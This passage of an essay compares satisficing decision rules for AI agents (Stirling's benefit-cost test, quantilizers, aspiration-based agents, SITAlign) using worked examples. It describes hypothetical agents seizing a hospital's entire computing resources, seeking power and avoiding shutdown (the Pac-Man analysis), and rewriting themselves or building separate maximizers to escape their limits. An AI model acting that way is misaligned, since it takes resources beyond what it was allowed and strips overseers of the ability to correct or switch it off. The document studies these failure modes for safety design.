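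Comparing benefit and cost in euros rather than as shares makes the servers acceptable again. All three options then pass at q = 1, so the tie-breaker decides. An agent that picks the option with the highest benefit, benefit minus cost, or ratio of benefit to cost takes over the building. One that picks the lowest cost uses a server, and one that picks at random takes over the building a third of the time.

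A cap on benefit has a stronger effect. Suppose the hospital's doctors can review only €20 worth of results in the morning, so the designer counts no benefit beyond that. The selectabilities become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, while the rejectabilities stay at 0.08, 0.08 and 0.83, so the servers pass and the takeover fails. Any cap below €100 has this effect, because the takeover then returns less per euro than the servers. But to set the cap, the designer must decide how much benefit is enough, the kind of judgment Stirling's group wanted to avoid when it gave up aspiration levels.

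### Cost as a penalty on side effects

The takeover looks attractive partly because its cost score counts only electricity and omits the disruption to hospital staff, who need those computers. A designer could use rejectability to penalize side effects, which are changes the agent causes on the way to its goal. If the designer sets the cost of the disruption above €900, the takeover's total cost exceeds €1,000 and it fails the test.

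The protection covers only the harms that someone has scored, as the drone's flight over the footpath showed. A penalty that measures how unusual an action is would not need a list of harms. Dima and colleagues suggest penalizing the agent for departing from a default policy, such as a record of what people do in similar situations. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the agent is certain to take an action that has probability p under the default policy, the divergence is ln(1/p).

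Suppose staff running the same analysis use server 1 on 60 percent of nights, server 2 on 39.9 percent and the whole building on 0.1 percent. The unusualness penalties are 0.51, 0.92 and 6.91, which give rejectabilities of 0.06, 0.11 and 0.83. The takeover still passes because its selectability is 0.98. At q = 1, an option with that selectability fails only if its cost is more than 50 times the combined cost of the other two. If benefit is capped at €20, the unusualness penalty is enough to exclude the takeover and leave both servers acceptable.

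### Options that keep other options open

Some researchers fear that capable agents will gather resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals, because an agent can achieve more with more resources and nothing once it is switched off. Turner and others proved a version of this for optimal agents in 2021. Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the agent does not have to be optimal.

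Their introductory example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player's character goes left, a ghost kills it at once. If it goes right, it can go on to reach either a cherry or an apple. Give the three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which can be done in six ways. A maximizer goes for the outcome worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses at random between the two outcomes that reach it:

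| Value of dying | Number of orders | Maximizer goes left | Satisficer goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Always | Half the time |
| 5 | 2 | Never | Half the time |
| 0 | 2 | Never | Never |
| Average | | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Over the six orders, the satisficer stays alive exactly as often as the maximizer, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive and both rules distinguish outcomes only by their values.

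Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable if some fixed rearrangement of the values makes it favour right whenever it had favoured left. If n such rearrangements lead to different settings, at least n settings favour right for each one that favours left. They prove this for maximizing, minimizing, satisficing and any other rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller. They say an agent seeks power when it moves to states from which it could do well under a wide range of goals.

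Stirling's test meets these conditions if benefit and cost both belong to the outcome. The agent is then a satisficer with utility J and a threshold of zero, at least if it chooses at random from the accepted set. Converting the scores to shares makes no difference, because rearranging the scores among the outcomes leaves the totals unchanged. For example, suppose the three outcomes have selectabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rejectabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. At q = 1 the first two pass, and rearranging the pairs of scores among the outcomes gives the same frequencies as in the satisficer's column above.

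The result can change if the designer fixes the costs and only the benefits vary. Suppose the designer wants the agent to accept being switched off and sets the costs at 0.10 for dying and 0.45 for each fruit, while the benefits 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are rearranged as before. Dying always passes, and a fruit passes only if its benefit is 0.5. In two of the six orders no fruit passes, and the agent goes left for certain. In the other four one fruit passes, and the agent goes left half the time, so it never favours staying alive.

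A cost score can therefore counteract the tendency, if the designer thinks to assign a cost to continued operation. However, the acceptance test contributes little to this effect, since a maximizer of J with the same costs goes left in all six orders.

An agent that checks its options in a fixed order and stops at the first acceptable one can also fall outside the theorem. If it looks left first, then with the earlier scores and with costs attached to the outcomes, it goes left in four of the six orders. But an agent that looked right first would always go right, so stopping early is not a safeguard by itself.

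Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. The two researchers count possible settings of a rule, and designers don't choose settings at random. An agent must also be able to carry out plans for gaining power. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration, leaving the first room makes many more final screens possible, so an ideal maximizer leaves under most rewards. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out, whatever the reward. Goodrich and colleagues' controllers plan only one or two steps ahead, which would likewise keep them from long-term schemes with or without an acceptance test.

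### An agent that rewrites itself

An agent that starts with a satisficing rule may be able to change it. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content when its expected utility reaches a set level. With a target of an expected nine paperclips, for instance, it can stop once it is 90 percent sure it has made ten. Armstrong argues that an easy way for such an agent to meet its target is to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer of the same utility would never do worse in expectation, unless others penalize the agent for being one.

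Armstrong's post cites an example from a reader. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect 9. She therefore meets her target in expectation by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

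The same argument applies to a rule that compares benefit with cost. Suppose Sally has an entry fee of 9 paperclips instead of a target, and she accepts any option whose benefit covers the fee. After winning the toss, she accepts the first prize because its 9 paperclips equal the fee. Before the toss, she rejects playing as a satisficer, which is worth only 8.5 paperclips, and accepts playing as a maximizer, which just covers the fee.

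Under Stirling's second condition, which removes dominated options, Sally would not need to rewrite herself. The prize of 10 dominates the prize of 9 because both come with the same fee, so she would hold out for 10. But then she already behaves like a maximizer in this game. The same condition could also require an agent to rewrite itself, if the rewritten version would bring more benefit at no extra cost.

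Several readers objected that a satisficer already at its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would also meet the target, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. His argument thus shows that the agent is indifferent to becoming a maximizer, which is weaker than his title's claim that it wants to. How likely the change is depends on what other acceptable plans the agent has and how it chooses among them. Armstrong expects the agent to find rewriting itself as a maximizer attractive because this may be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

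Another reader pointed out that an agent could choose a whole strategy in advance. Sally could decide to refuse the first prize if she won the toss. She would not need to rewrite herself, but Armstrong took this to mean that such satisficers often behave as maximizers already. The danger also remains if an agent can't change its own code, because it could build a separate maximizer.

A designer who uses Stirling's method can score rewriting and building other agents as costs, or remove them from the list of options. Armstrong doubts this would be easy, and says the criteria for such a ban would have to be exceedingly well programmed. The heater's controller doesn't need a ban because its only options are four power settings, but the argument matters for agents that can write and run programs.

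### Other designs that do not maximize

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. Dima and colleagues describe it as an agent that picks at random from the top few percent of a "base distribution" of actions, ranked by expected return. If the hospital's agent uses the staff's habits as its base and picks from the top 10 percent, the takeover makes up 0.1 of those 10 percentage points, so the agent takes over the building on 1 percent of nights.

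Nobody has to score the harm to use this limit, but the base distribution must be safe. If all three options were equally likely in the base, the top 10 percent would consist entirely of the takeover. Even a 1 percent chance each night gives a 63 percent chance of at least one takeover in a hundred nights. Turner and Tadepalli also prove that quantilizers with a uniform base tend to keep options open, as satisficers do.

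Dima and colleagues' own agent evaluates what it does by several measures, which it never combines into one value. The user specifies an acceptable region, such as buying ten oranges or apples in total at no more than €1 each, and the agent chooses actions so that the expected totals fall within it. If the drone's operator wanted to photograph 50 welds using at most 50 Wh, the drone could fly route B three times out of four and route C otherwise. It would average 50 welds and 48 Wh, although no single flight would photograph exactly 50.

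Their algorithm guarantees that the expected totals stay in the region if the goal is feasible, but it needs a model of an environment with finitely many states, none of which can recur. A region can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, which partly answers Armstrong. An agent asked for between €10 and €20 of work has no reason to maximize work, since that would take it out of the region. But the limit applies only to the average, so the agent could still take over the building with a probability of up to 1 percent, because 0.01 × €1,000 + 0.99 × €10 is about €20.

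Dima and colleagues therefore use the freedom the goal leaves to apply further safety criteria, including how far the agent departs from a default policy and its "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable it could make its environment. They advise against fully minimizing any of these criteria, because that would be optimizing again, and suggest a random choice weighted towards safer actions.

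*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models. It introduces SITAlign, a method that steers a model's answers as it produces them, without retraining. SITAlign maximizes one primary objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. For example, a user might ask for the most helpful answer that scores at least 5 out of 10 for harmlessness. If three candidates scored 9, 7 and 5 for helpfulness and 3, 6 and 9 for harmlessness, SITAlign would choose the second, because the first falls below the threshold and the third is less helpful. Under Stirling's test, by contrast, a large enough benefit can always make up for a finite cost.

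SITAlign still maximizes its primary objective. The work includes theoretical guarantees and experiments in three settings, but leaves open whether satisficing reduces reward overoptimization, in which a model scores better on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for.

In the hospital example, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Chance of taking over the building |
|---|---|
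| Highest benefit, with no test | 100% |
| Stirling's test on shares, q = 1 | 100% |
| Stirling's test in euros, then a random choice | 33% |
| Stirling's test on shares, benefit capped at €20 | 0% |
| Quantilizer, top 10 percent of staff habits | 1% |
| Expected benefit between €10 and €20 | Up to 1% |
| Highest benefit with a cost limit of €50 | 0% |

The two zeros depend on how much the electricity for a takeover costs. If the agent found a way to take over the building for €15 of electricity, the takeover would meet the cost limit. It would also be the only option to pass Stirling's test with capped benefits, since its benefit per euro would be 20/15 = 1.33, above the average of 40/35 = 1.14. Both chances would rise to 100 percent. The quantilizer's chance would stay at 1 percent, because it depends on how rarely staff use the whole building, not on the cost of electricity.

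### What the group claimed

Stirling and colleagues presented their method as an additional tool, "certainly not as a panacea", and did not offer it as a safeguard against dangerous agents. They are therefore not at fault that the test lets extreme options through, but a designer can't assume that a method prevents such options because it is called "satisficing".

A. M. Andrew reviewed Stirling's 2003 book in the journal *Kybernetes* in 2005. He judged that Stirling had made a good case, and said he would be inclined to choose this version of decision theory for a social or economic study. He saw support for it in the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 1 unit if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds half a unit to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet people will pay only a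 modest sum to play.

Andrew suggests that players doubt whether any bank could pay the largest prizes, and he takes their behaviour to support a theory with several objectives. But that doubt could also explain the behaviour of a maximizer with one objective. If the bank can pay no more than 1,024 units, the expected winnings are only 6 units.

Andrew's main reservation was that the approach needs "many rather arbitrary choices by the analyst". He reports the book's defence that such choices are unavoidable when modelling a process that nobody understands well, and that standard game theory is no better. This defence is reasonable in social science, where researchers can check a model against what people do and correct it. But in an autonomous agent, these choices determine what the agent does, and the designer may discover a bad one only after the agent has acted on it.
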